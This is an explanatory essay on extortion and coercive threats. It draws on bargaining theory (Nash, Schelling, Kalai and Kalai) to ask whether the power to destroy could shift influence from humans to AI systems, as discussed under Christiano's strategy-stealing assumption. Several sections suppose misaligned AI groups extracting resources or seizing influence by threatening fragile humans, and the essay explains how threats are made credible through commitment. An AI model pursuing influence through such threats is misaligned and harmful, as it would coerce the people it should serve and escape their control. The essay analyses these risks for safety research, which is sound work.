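# Extortion and Coercive Threats: How the Power to Destroy Shifts Influence Without Being Used

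## How can a threat that is never carried out change who holds influence?

Coercion is controlling what people do by force or threats. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in his encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, distinguishes physical coercion, in which one person pushes or imprisons another, from volitional coercion, in which one person arranges matters so that another has to act to avoid some harm. A robber with a gun uses volitional coercion, and doesn't need to fire if the victim complies. Extortion is volitional coercion for gain, in which someone demands resources and threatens harm they would otherwise have no reason to inflict. Criminals use extortion, governments have used it against one another, and some philosophers and AI researchers worry that it could help decide who controls the long-term future.

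Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a simple case. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She tells Bob she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Alice's statement is a threat, an announced intention to harm someone unless they do, or don't do, a stated thing. Alice is the threatener and Bob is the target. The $10,000 that Bob stands to lose is the threatened harm (H), the $500 is the execution cost (c), and the $1,000 is the demand (x). Four outcomes are possible.

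| What happens | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens and Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If Bob pays, Alice gains $1,000 without pressing anything. They still own $20,000 between them, but Bob's share drops from 50% to 45%.

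Whether Bob pays depends on the threat's credibility, meaning how strongly he believes that Alice would press the button. He has reason to doubt it, since pressing it after he refuses would only make her $500 poorer. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) treated it as usual for a threat to harm the threatener if carried out, so that the threatener has to make it plausible enough to work. Even a small chance that Alice will act may be enough. If Bob refuses, he should expect to lose $10,000 times the chance that she goes through with it. So if $1,000 really does buy him safety, he does better to pay whenever he puts that chance above one in ten. If other people are watching, paying loses him more than $1,000, because it invites them to try the same thing. Alice can raise his estimate with a commitment, a binding choice of future behavior made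 so that others will take it into account. For example, she might wire the button to a timer that only Bob's payment stops. Bob can also try to commit himself, by binding himself never to pay.

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, a companion piece, Baumann gives three rough conditions for extortion to work well, and Alice's button meets them all. She could gain $1,000 but lose at most $500. Refusing saves Bob $1,000 if she is bluffing, but leaves him $9,000 worse off than paying would if she is not. Pressing the button would also do twenty times as much damage to him as to her.

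### Extortion, trade and retaliation

Baumann grants that the payoffs have the same structure as ordinary bargaining. Alice and Bob both do better if Bob pays than if Alice presses the button, and his payment settles how they divide the $10,500 that the button would have destroyed. The difference from trade appears only when we compare these outcomes with the first row of the table, where Alice makes no threat. A shopkeeper who won't sell at a customer's price leaves the customer no worse off than before, whereas Alice leaves Bob with nothing if he won't pay what she demands.

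Baumann calls that first row the default option, and suggests that it might mean whatever each side would have done by simply pursuing its own interests. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, puts the distinction as a set of conditions on the outcomes:

- The threatener does best if the target surrenders.
- The target does worse by surrendering than under the default.
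- The threatener does worse by carrying out the threat than by backing down or never having made it.
- The target does worse if the threatener carries out the threat than under the default.

The first three conditions are enough for a threat. The fourth makes it extortion, and a threat to walk away from a deal does not meet it. The fourth condition also means that Bob would have preferred a world in which Alice could not make credible threats at all. These conditions do not settle who is in the right. Depending on where one sets the default, many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extortion for fair treatment.

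Retaliation also hurts both sides, but it responds to something harmful or uncooperative that the other side has done. Suppose Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, then pressing her button in effect costs her $2,500 and destroys $11,000 of Bob's money (the example lets his balance go below zero). Each dollar she gives up now destroys $4.40 of his instead of $20, and she risks $2,500 in the hope of gaining $1,000. Baumann suspects that such mechanisms, including criminal prosecution, are one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare in everyday life. He also thinks people condemn extortion and accept retaliation for a practical reason, which is that most of them are worse off in a world where extortion works and better off in one where wrongdoers expect retaliation.

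Alice's threat is compellence, which aims to make someone act or give something up. Bob's is deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting. Ellsberg analyzed both the same way because he considered any use of threats to influence people's choices to be coercion. This overlap is awkward for a group that refuses to threaten destruction whatever others do (from here on, a restrained group), because it gives up the influence that comes from Bob's kind of threat as well as Alice's.

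### The disputed baseline

These distinctions all depend on a default, and the parties to a real dispute often disagree about what it is. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives several examples. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed that the default was no nuclear missiles in Cuba, which made the Soviet Union the side disrupting it. The Soviets assumed that a country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. In a dispute over a pay cut, the union's default is the company's long-standing policy of decent pay, while the managers' default is a company that makes a profit. Skilled negotiators try to shift the default. For example, an envoy who regrets that he may not be able to control his own army when it arrives is presenting the harm as something that will happen by default unless the other side helps him prevent it.

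The hardest of these cases is a photographer who catches an adulterous couple on film and sells them the pictures. This looks like blackmail, but the couple may have wandered into a shot of something else, and the photographer may be charging for the loss of a picture he would have published anyway. Or he may never set out to catch anyone, but photographers who avoid the places where couples meet can't make a living, so only those who go there stay in the trade.

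Philosophers have debated how to distinguish threats from offers since Robert Nozick's 1969 article on coercion. As Kiener explains, Nozick compared a proposal with two baselines, the normally expected course of events and the morally required one. The two usually give the same answer, but they differ in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain thing. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick chose whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat, but critics objected to giving the recipient's preferences so much weight.

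The legal scholar Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, replaces the moral baseline with a factual test of whether the threatened act would have happened if nobody could have made the threat. If it would have, the speaker is giving a warning, and silencing him helps no one, because the harm would then arrive without any chance to negotiate. If it would not have, the threat is contrived. Alice's threat is contrived because she would never spend $500 to ruin Bob for its own sake. It may still be credible, since people who have made a threat sometimes carry it out from anger, to protect their reputation, or because they have taken steps that leave them little choice.

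This test comes closest to the definition of extortion above, in which the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict the harm. But a test based only on prediction classes the slave owner's proposal as a warning, because he was going to beat the slave anyway. Elhauge avoids that result by applying the test only to acts that are otherwise lawful and leaving other acts to the laws that already forbid them. States, or groups that share no legal system, can't restrict the test this way. They are also the parties most likely to disagree about what would have happened without the threat.

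### The strategy-stealing assumption

Extortion between two people moves money. AI safety researchers have come to the question of whether threats could shift influence between whole groups through an argument that shares of influence should stay roughly the same.

The mathematical core comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. The shares are never negative and always add up to one, and they may depend on a fact about the world that no player knows. The game is symmetric, meaning that if the players trade places, their shares trade places with them. Taylor proved that in such a game a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for any whole number *k* above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, provided it knows how the other side chooses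 its moves.

To prove this for *k* = 100, suppose that the players form a hundred groups of equal size, ninety-nine of them human and one made up of AI systems with goals that no human shares. The AI group chooses its moves by some policy, possibly a random one. Each human group copies that policy and draws its own moves from it independently. The groups now differ only in name, so by symmetry they all have the same expected share. The shares add up to one, so each group expects a hundredth and the humans together expect ninety-nine hundredths. The humans don't need to understand the unknown fact about the world, because it affects their copies of the policy in the same way as the original.

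The result is weaker than it may sound, because it guarantees a majority at most its proportional share, and often less. A coalition of 60 players out of 100 can form only one full copy of a rival coalition of 40, so the theorem guarantees it only half the prize. A commenter on the post pointed out that in some games, coalitions of nearly two-thirds can get no more than half. The theorem guarantees minorities nothing useful. Taylor constructed a symmetric game in which the prize goes to whoever picks the most popular action, so any majority acting together can take nearly everything. Copying is also harder than the formalism implies. The best way for a group to gain resources depends on its circumstances, so it has to copy its rival's method of turning circumstances into plans, and Taylor admitted that it is not obvious how to do that.

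In an essay called *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to real-world competition for influence. The name comes from proofs about games such as Gomoku, in which the second player can't have a guaranteed win because the first player could steal the winning strategy. Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to gain influence over the long run, a human group of similar size has a matching strategy that would gain it about as much. He means flexible influence, which its holders can decide how to use later. If the assumption holds, people who control 99% of the world's resources today can expect to control about 99% of what matters later on.

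The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), illustrates the idea with a utilitarian competing against an agent that wants only paperclips. The utilitarian does everything the paperclip maker does until the end, when one builds paperclips and the other builds happy lives. Christiano offered the assumption as a rough approximation and discussed eleven ways it might fail. Several have nothing to do with threats, such as the difficulty of building AI systems that pursue human goals.

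### Why a threat is hard to copy

Taylor's proof needs a total that nobody can shrink, and the power to destroy is the power to shrink it. Take a restrained group that holds 60 units of resources and a threatener that holds 40. The threatener can destroy 30 of the other group's units at a cost of 5 to itself. If it does, the two are left with 30 and 35, and a world of 100 units has become a world of 65. If the restrained group instead hands over, say, 10 units to be left in peace, the two are level at 50 each and the total is still 100. The threatener's share of influence, meaning its fraction of all the resources and decision-making power there is, has gone from 40% to 50% without an attack. (How much it could really extract is a matter for bargaining theory, and the 10 is only an illustration.)

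In this example, the threatener would lose 5 units by carrying out the threat, but its share would rise to about 54% (35 of 65 units). A threatener that cared only about its share would rather attack than accept the 10 units, so its announcement would be a warning in Elhauge's sense. Extortion proper requires a threatener that also cares how much there is to own, and so prefers 50 units out of 100 to 35 out of 65.

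In Christiano's own, starker case, 1% of the agents in the world threaten to destroy it unless they get an even split with everyone else. If the other 99% believe the threat, they are better off accepting half of the world than losing all of it, so the minority's share grows fiftyfold without anyone using the weapon. The majority could try to steal this strategy by dividing into ninety-nine groups, as in Taylor's proof, and having each threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. But three such groups already want more than there is. Baumann calls this a threat auction, and notes that when a target can't satisfy everyone, some of the threateners become more likely to carry out their threats. Copying worked in the unit-sum game because a hundred groups could play the same strategy and still divide up the whole prize, but if a hundred groups make this threat, there may well be nothing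 left to divide.

Even a single rival group of equal size may be unable to match a threat, partly because humans are physically vulnerable. They die of infections, and they need breathable air, food crops and a tolerable climate. An AI system that runs on electricity needs none of these things, so it can put them at risk without endangering itself, and humans have no comparable threat to make in return. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail biological humans among the ways the assumption could fail. Equally capable AI systems on the human side don't remove the problem. Carlsmith separates the labor that protects something from the values that direct the labor and from the thing people value. Parents may hire a guard who is a match for any intruder, but their children are still just as easy to hurt.

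Fragility on the target's side increases the harm that can be threatened, and indifference on the threatener's side reduces what it would lose by carrying out the threat. A group that would miss little in a ruined world can threaten to ruin it at little loss to itself, while a group that loves what is in that world would be threatening to hurt itself too. This advantage shrinks when the two sides value the same things, and Baumann suggests that some extorters would hold back for that reason. Carlsmith describes the extreme case of "locust-like" values, which favor consuming resources as fast as possible. An agent with such values would not be swayed by the argument that a conflict would be wasteful.

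A restrained group may also refuse to threaten anyone, even if it has the same weapon as its rival and is no more fragile. It may think such threats are wrong in themselves, as many people think lying and stealing are. Or it may only be cautious, since every threat carries some risk that it will have to be carried out, and that risk is worse for a group that minds the result more. Carlsmith adds a case in which some agents gain an advantage because they never stop to think about what they are doing, even though they would regret it if they did.

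Carlsmith distinguishes failures of this kind from arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. In an arms race, all sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so they could all gain from an agreement if they trusted one another to keep it. Extortion only partly fits that description. Everyone loses if someone carries out a threat, but a threat that works is a transfer to the side that made it, and that side has no wish to see threats abolished.

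### What threats could do to trade between groups

The stakes are highest when groups want very different things and hope to coexist by trading. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how good such trades could be. If most people want a comfortable and fairly conventional utopia, and a minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold, the first group could take the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy. Each would get something close to the best future it can imagine. The minority might reach such a deal even if it started out with far less power.

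Threats could undo this. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, one party cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and the other doesn't care at all. The second can then threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless the first hands over resources, which the second will use for things the first considers worthless. Unlike a trading partner, the second party leaves the first worse off than if it had never existed, whatever the first decides.

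The essay identifies two dangers. The more obvious one is that somebody carries out a threat. On many moral views, terrible things weigh more heavily than good things of the same size, and they may also take fewer resources to produce. If so, even a small fraction of all resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. The other danger exists even if no threat is ever carried out. People with the right values, whatever those are, may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion.

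Threats could take "most of their resources" from targets, but Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they have not looked into threats in any depth, and they don't model how much a group would lose or how often it would give in. Bob lost a tenth of what he had to one threat. Losing most of it would take much larger demands, or a long series of them, and he would have to keep giving in. Still, the argument does show a weak point in the case for optimism about trade, which assumes that the worst a partner can do is decline the deal.

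### Stopping the minority

Christiano's answer to the 1% who threaten to destroy the world was that the other 99% can stop them, and so don't have to copy them. Most societies deal with extortion this way. If things go well, the police arrest people who run protection rackets, and shopkeepers don't set up rackets of their own. Carlsmith describes much the same thing as the classic remedy for values that win by ruthless means, which is to prevent or constrain the kind of competition in which ruthlessness is an advantage.

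This works only if the majority is large enough to win without suffering the harm it is trying to avoid. A majority of ninety-nine against one seems safe, but sixty against forty does not if the forty can destroy half of what the sixty own. The majority also has to find out in time. It can confiscate a half-built weapon, but once the weapon is ready and the threat is believable, trying to seize it may set it off. As destruction becomes easier, the majority has to watch more places. If a very small group could destroy everything from anywhere, leaving one place unpoliced would be enough to bring the problem back.

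Its members must also act together, which Baumann treats as a public goods problem because everyone benefits when threats become harder to make, but each would rather someone else made the effort. Agents who don't know whether they will end up as threateners or targets have good reason to support general measures against extortion, because it destroys value on average. That reason weakens for anyone who becomes confident of always being the threatener. Moorhouse and MacAskill are also unsure that all the groups concerned would accept a legal system that reliably prevents such threats, or that it would last if they did.

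The majority must also be willing to use force, so a restrained group has to be clear about what its restraint covers. A group that refuses to threaten destruction can still inspect laboratories, seize weapons and arrest the people who build them. If it also rules out all force or all threats of punishment, it can't stop the 1% and has to rely on neighbors with fewer scruples to do it.

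## How much does the power to destroy change a negotiated split?

In the running example, the threatener has 40 units and the restrained group has 60. The threatener can destroy 30 of the restrained group's units by using up 5 of its own. The restrained group would rather give up 29 units than lose 30, but it would also rather give up only 1, so the threat alone doesn't determine the amount. Bargaining theorists work it out starting from the disagreement point, which is what each side ends up with if talks fail. Without the weapon, that would be 40 for the threatener and 60 for the restrained group. If the threatener has committed itself to attack when talks fail, it would be 35 and 30.

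In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash imagined two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill who each know exactly what the other wants. He took their disagreement point as given and argued that they would choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. Here, an attack would leave the threatener with 35 units and the restrained group with 30, and avoiding it would save 35 units between them. The product is largest when each group gains 17.5, which gives the threatener 52.5 units and the restrained group 47.5.

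### Choosing a threat

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended this to cases where the two sides choose the disagreement point themselves. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, summarize his model as a two-stage game. Each side first picks a threat, an action it will take if there is no deal, and the two threats together fix the disagreement point. The sides then use Nash's earlier rule to divide the gains from avoiding that point.

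If they can pay each other freely, they share those gains equally, and what each side gets depends only on how far apart the two disagreement payoffs are:

Threatener's settlement = ½ × 100 + ½ × (threatener's disagreement payoff − target's disagreement payoff)

Without threats, this gives the threatener 50 − 10 = 40 units, so nothing changes hands. With the threat, it gets 50 + 2.5 = 52.5, a transfer of 12.5 units. The threat lowers the threatener's payoff at the disagreement point by 5 and the other side's by 30. This shifts the difference between the two payoffs by 25 in the threatener's favor, and the threatener gains half of that in the settlement.

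Now suppose the other group has an equal weapon and can give up 5 of its own units to destroy 30 of the threatener's. Each cell below gives the disagreement point, then the settlement, with the threatener's units first in each.

| | Other group makes no threat | Other group threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener makes no threat** | 40, 60 → 40, 60 | 10, 55 → 27.5, 72.5 |
| **Threatener threatens** | 35, 30 → 52.5, 47.5 | 5, 25 → 40, 60 |

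Each side does better by threatening, whatever the other does. If both threaten, they end up with the same split as if neither had a weapon. In this model, a group that has the weapon but refuses to threaten gets 47.5 units instead of 60.

Nash's rule also produces the even split in Christiano's example, where 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world. The disagreement point is zero for everyone, so the two bargainers, the 1% and the other 99%, divide the 100 units equally. The larger group's size doesn't increase its share, because the rule counts the group as one bargainer.

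### Why the rival theories agree

Other theorists had their own solutions. Howard Raiffa proposed a scheme for arbitrators in 1953, and Reinhard Selten worked out a value for games with successive moves in his 1960 dissertation. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) points out that all of these solutions give the same answer for two players who know each other's payoffs and can make side payments. A shorter article, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), explains that they agree because side payments put the best available deals on a straight line, along which one side gains exactly what the other loses. The theories differ in how they get from the disagreement point to a deal, but on such a line they all raise both sides' payoffs by the same amount.

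Nash's product rule and a rule that gives both sides equal gains produce different splits if transfers are wasteful. Suppose half of what the restrained group hands over is lost on the way. Under Nash's rule, the group would hand over 10 units and the threatener would receive 5. Under the equal-gains rule, the group would hand over almost 17 and the threatener would receive a little over 8.

Kalai and Kalai call the common answer the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive", and they compute it by splitting the game in two. One part is a team game, in which both sides receive the average of their payoffs and so want the same thing. The other is a zero-sum game made of half the difference between their payoffs, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. The running example splits like this, again with the threatener first:

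| The threatener | Payoffs | Team game | Zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | 40, 60 | 50, 50 | −10, 10 |
| attacks | 35, 30 | 32.5, 32.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |

In the team game, both sides want the threatener to hold back, and each gets 50. In the zero-sum game, the threatener prefers to attack, because attacking puts it 2.5 above the average instead of 10 below. The threatener therefore ends up with 50 + 2.5 = 52.5, and the restrained group with 50 − 2.5 = 47.5. There is no attack, because the two groups act according to the team game and use the zero-sum game only to set the side payment.

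Kalai and Kalai offer the coco value mainly as a guide for arbitrators, not as a description of what people do. They derive it from a list of requirements, including that a player can never gain by losing an option. This assumes that a group can never do better by giving up a weapon. They defend the requirement with the example of two neighbors who share a lawn. Whichever neighbor waters it gains $1, and the other gains $5. If the neighbor with a broken sprinkler always came out ahead, each would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first.

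The coco value does not distinguish extortion from trade, because that distinction depends on a default and the coco value does not use one. Suppose only one of the neighbors can water the lawn. If she refuses, she loses $1 and he loses $5, so under the coco value, he pays her $2, half the difference. She would earn the same amount by threatening to destroy $5 of his property at a cost of $1 to herself. Kalai and Kalai concede that if she owned the lawn and he merely liked looking at it, it might seem unfair for her to charge him.

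He could also try walking away, expecting her to water anyway to get her $1. She could commit first by leaving her gardener irrevocable orders to water only if he pays $4. Kalai and Kalai argue that an arbitrator has to balance such rival commitments. Outside arbitration, the split may depend heavily on who commits first.

### Two other predictions

Nash's result, a transfer of 12.5, assumes that the threatener is committed to attacking if talks fail but not to any particular demand. Other assumptions about commitment lead to very different results.

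In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) conclude that a threat can't extract money if the threatener would lose by carrying it out and can't commit to doing so in advance. Like Alice with her button, the threatener would only make itself poorer by attacking after a refusal, so it backs down. The restrained group can foresee this and pays nothing.

They find, however, that a threatener can't credibly promise to hold back after being paid when it would benefit from carrying out the threat, as it would if it cared only about its share of influence. If the game lasts a fixed number of rounds, the target pays nothing and the threatener attacks. If the game can go on forever, the target may be able to prevent an attack with a stream of payments, because the threatener would lose the later ones by attacking.

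At the other extreme, the threatener can commit to one final demand and to attacking if it is refused. It can then ask for just under 30 units. The restrained group pays because that leaves it with a little over 30, while refusing leaves it with exactly 30. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, called the study of such moves a tactical approach to bargaining and applied it to cases ranging from massive retaliation to taking the right of way from a taxi.

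| What the threatener can do | Transfer | Threatener | Restrained group |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't commit to a costly attack | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| It can commit to attack, and the sides share the gains equally | 12.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| It can commit to attack and make a final demand | almost 30 | almost 70 | just over 30 |

The target might make the final offer instead. If the threatener really has committed itself to attacking unless both sides sign a deal, it will have only 35 units if talks fail, so it should be willing to pay almost 5 units to avoid carrying out its own threat. The possible transfers therefore run from −5 to 30, and Nash's 12.5 is the midpoint. That compromise is in a sense arbitrary, since it rests on the assumption of equal bargaining skill.

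Abreu and Pearce give a better reason to expect a split close to Nash's. In their model, two sides bargain over many rounds and take actions that affect each other in the meantime, as countries do before they sign a trade treaty. There is a small chance that either side is a stubborn type that follows a fixed plan whatever happens, so an ordinary bargainer can gain by pretending to be one. Abreu and Pearce prove that, as this chance approaches zero, each side can secure almost exactly its share under Nash's threat model. It does so by demanding that share in every round, accepting nothing less, and carrying out the threat Nash recommends while it waits. The model fits tariffs or embargoes better than a weapon that destroys 30 units once, because it requires a harmful act that a bargainer can keep up and then stop.

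### How the price depends on harm and cost

In Nash's model, the threatener receives a transfer of (H − c)/2, where H is the threatened harm and c is the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat. If c is at least as large as H, the threatener does best to make no threat.

| | c = 0 | c = 5 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H = 10** | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| **H = 30** | 15 | 12.5 | 5 |
| **H = 60** | 30 | 27.5 | 20 |

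The transfer is the same however much the threatener owns. A group with 10 of the 100 units and the same weapon would also extract 12.5 units, more than doubling its holdings.

The target can protect itself by reducing the harm an attack would do or by increasing the threatener's own losses from attacking. In Nash's model, each unit of either lowers the payment by half a unit. Shelters that would prevent 10 units of harm would lower the payment by 5, so if extortion were the only danger, they would be worth building only if they cost less than 5. If the threatener can commit to its threat and make a final demand, the shelters would save the target the full 10, while increasing the threatener's losses would save nothing unless it broke the commitment. If the threatener can't commit at all, the target is already safe as long as attacking would leave the threatener worse off.

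Some earlier methods ignored what the threatener would lose by attacking. They calculated separately what each side could guarantee itself if the other did its worst. In the running example, the threatener can guarantee itself 40 units by doing nothing, and the restrained group can be sure of only 30. Dividing the 100 units on that basis gives the threatener 55 and the group 45, even if the threatener would lose everything it owns in an attack. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) notes that Lloyd Shapley, whose work this approach builds on, had himself recognized that it can't distinguish threats that hurt only the target from threats that hurt both sides.

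### When the assumptions fail

Nash's result assumes that deals are binding. In the running example, the threatener still has its weapon after receiving its 12.5 units. If it can make the same threat again, a second settlement on the same terms leaves it with 65 units and the restrained group with 35, and a third leaves them with 77.5 and 22.5. The payments would stop only when the restrained group had about 5 units left, at which point the threatener would lose as much from an attack as the target would. A target that expected this would have little reason to make the first payment. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge the problem for international relations, where it may be hard to find an arbitrator who can make countries honor their commitments.

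The threat also has to be binding. In a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce argue that this requirement is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's original one-shot model.

Both sides also have to know the payoffs. If the restrained group thinks that the threatener would lose 25 units in an attack instead of 5, it will expect to pay 2.5, while the threatener holds out for 12.5. Each side has a motive to mislead the other by understating its own losses from an attack. Kalai and Kalai cite a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about buyers and sellers who each know only what the item is worth to themselves. It shows that, in general, no way of negotiating can ensure that they trade whenever both could gain. When the alternative to a deal is an attack, such a failure means that somebody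 carries out a threat even though both sides would have been better off settling.

Kalai and Kalai extend the coco value to some cases of private information where the relevant facts come out afterwards, so that payments can depend on them. In one of their examples, two professional wrestlers can earn a bonus by staging a good show, but they disagree about which of them would win a real fight. They can hold a private bout first and let the result decide the side payment. It is hard to think of an equivalent for a weapon that could ruin the world, because a test can show how much damage the weapon does but not how much its owner would mind living with the consequences.

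Nash's formula also requires side payments in something that both sides value at the same rate and can transfer without loss. Money comes close, but decision-making power may not, because it is often attached to particular offices or territories. The formula leaves out attitudes to risk as well. A group that is terrified of losing half of what it has may give up more than 12.5 to remove a small chance of an attack. Kalai and Kalai say that a theory for players with different attitudes to risk would have to choose between competing principles.

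### More than two parties

A group of 60 units rarely bargains as one party. Kohlberg and Neyman, building on work by John Harsanyi, extend Nash's model to any number of parties. In their formula, the parties are placed in an order, and each party is grouped with everyone ahead of it. The formula uses the largest lead this group's total payoff could have over everyone else's total if the others worked together to limit that lead. The party's value is the average of this figure over all possible orders.

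With two parties, this gives Nash's answer. Half the time the threatener comes first, alone, and can put itself 5 units ahead (35 against 30). Otherwise it comes last, so its group includes everyone and has all 100 units. The average of 5 and 100 is 52.5.

Now suppose the restrained group's 60 units belong to a very large number of separate owners, and the weapon hits all of them equally, including any who side with the threatener. Once a little over 40% of the owners have sided with the threatener, an attack would hurt the threatener's side more than the rest, so the weapon no longer helps. The transfer falls from 12.5 to about 5.2.

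This follows from a result in an earlier version of the paper, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), about a "spoiler", such as a corrupt official, who can wipe out the output of many people. If doing so costs the spoiler nothing, the position is worth about a quarter of the output. If it costs a fraction of the damage, that quarter is multiplied by the square of one minus the fraction. In the running example the cost is a sixth of the damage, so the threatener gets a quarter of 30, times 25/36, or about 5.2.

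The threatener does better if it can choose whom to hit, because it can then bargain with each owner separately. It takes half the difference between harm and cost each time, which adds up to 12.5 again. It would do better still if it could spare only one owner. In Kohlberg and Neyman's example, an official can approve just one of several equally profitable projects. With nine applicants, the official's position is worth 90% of the profit from the approved project, because the applicants compete with one another.

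In Christiano's example, if a hundred agents hold one unit each and one of them can destroy everything, the formula gives that agent 25.5 units. That is far more than the one unit it holds, but only about half of what it would get if the other ninety-nine bargained as one. The main advantage of acting together is that targets might be able to disarm the threatener. The model leaves this out, since its targets can only hand over units, so it doesn't show that targets should stay divided.

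The formula also suggests that if such weapons spread, their holders' combined share might grow. In a large population, two parties that could each destroy everything alone would together get about 42% of the total. Ten would get about 82%, and a still larger group would get nearly everything. If destruction required two parties to act together, however, they would get only a twelfth of the total between them, compared with a quarter for a single party able to do it alone. On these figures, dividing control of a weapon between two independent parties would remove two-thirds of its value for extortion.

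Other papers extend Nash's model in different ways. In Roger Myerson's *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* (1978), every possible set of players chooses a joint threat. Hart and Mas-Colell (2010), in *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, describe a multi-stage bargaining procedure in which players commit to threats, and they connect it to Shapley's value when players can make side payments. They also show that without side payments, the usual summary of what each coalition can achieve may be inadequate, even in a simple economy where people only exchange goods. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, derive the threats from what smaller coalitions could agree on among themselves.

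Kohlberg and Neyman assume in their formula that all the parties reach one agreement and waste nothing, though they acknowledge that other theorists have built models without this assumption. The assumption is strong when several parties hold the same weapon. If three of them each demanded half of the world, the formula would still divide 100 units among everyone and assign no probability to an attack.

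## Why would a target believe a threat that is costly to carry out?

In Nash's model, the threatener gets 12.5 units because it is committed to attacking if talks fail. Without that commitment, as Shavell and Spier concluded, a one-time threat should earn nothing if carrying it out would leave the threatener 5 units worse off. This follows from backward induction, which means predicting what a self-interested player would do at the last decision, then using that to predict the decision before it. Here the threatener decides last, and after a refusal it would rather keep 40 units than attack and have 35, so the restrained group can safely refuse.

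Schelling (1960) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threatener who would suffer from carrying out a threat never has a reason to do the harm, either before or after the target decides. But the threatener may well have a reason to bind itself to do the harm if the target refuses, because it won't have to follow through if the threat works.

### How likely an attack has to be

Bob did better to pay if he saw more than a one-in-ten chance that Alice would press her button, because her demand was a tenth of what he stood to lose. By the same reasoning, if the threatener would attack after a refusal with probability p, the restrained group does better to pay 12.5 units when

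p > x/H = 12.5/30, or about 42%

Ellsberg (1960) called this kind of threshold the "critical risk". In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, he asked how likely an American nuclear attack would have to seem before Soviet leaders preferred to strike first. If they struck first, they would lose the difference in value to them between peace and a war they had started. If they waited, they risked a larger loss, the difference between peace and being struck first. The critical risk is the smaller loss divided by the larger one. For a target of extortion, the smaller loss is the payment, x, and the larger one is the threatened harm, H, so the critical risk is x/H.

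Ellsberg wanted the Soviet threshold to be high, since a low one could make a first strike look sensible on the strength of an ambiguous warning. Targets of extortion also want a high threshold. If the weapon could destroy 60 units, a 21% chance of attack would be enough to make paying 12.5 worthwhile, while shelters that cut the harm to 20 units would raise the threshold to 62.5%. The threatener can lower it by asking for less. A demand for 3 units needs only a 10% chance of attack behind it, and a demand for 29 needs about 97%. (A group that dreads large losses would pay at lower probabilities than these.)

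A target deciding whether to comply compares its own losses from refusing with its own losses from complying. The threatener's losses aren't part of that comparison and matter only because they affect whether the threatener would go through with the attack. The political scientist Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, uses this point against the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener.

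### Giving up the power to back down

The most direct way to raise p is to remove the threatener's final choice about whether to carry out the threat. Alice's timer does this with a machine. Schelling suggested giving the job to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who loses nothing else by doing so. Slantchev adds that the step must be irreversible and visible to the other side. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a device that will automatically contaminate the whole atmosphere after a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, but it hasn't told the Americans, so the device doesn't deter them.

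Schelling compared commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognizes that one party to an accident may have been able to prevent it after the other no longer could. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who has to give way to avoid a crash. Slantchev interprets the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 similarly, using a deliberately simplified model. In the model, both superpowers would have fought if attacked, but the blockade left the Soviet Union to choose whether to make the move that would start a war.

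These methods make a threat believable by making it hard to back down, which also makes them dangerous. An automatic system will respond to a false alarm as readily as to a real refusal. Two sides may also commit themselves to incompatible demands before either learns what the other has done. Slantchev describes the mobilizations of July 1914 as an example. The Russian and German plans were very hard to stop or reverse once begun, and each government feared what the other could do if it waited.

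Loosely defined commitments tend to fail. After a refusal, both sides would like to find a way out of the threat, so a target looks in advance for any loophole the threatener could use. A threatener that has promised to punish "serious" defiance, for example, can later decide that the defiance wasn't serious. Schelling therefore recommended tying threats to visible acts and exact limits, even arbitrary ones.

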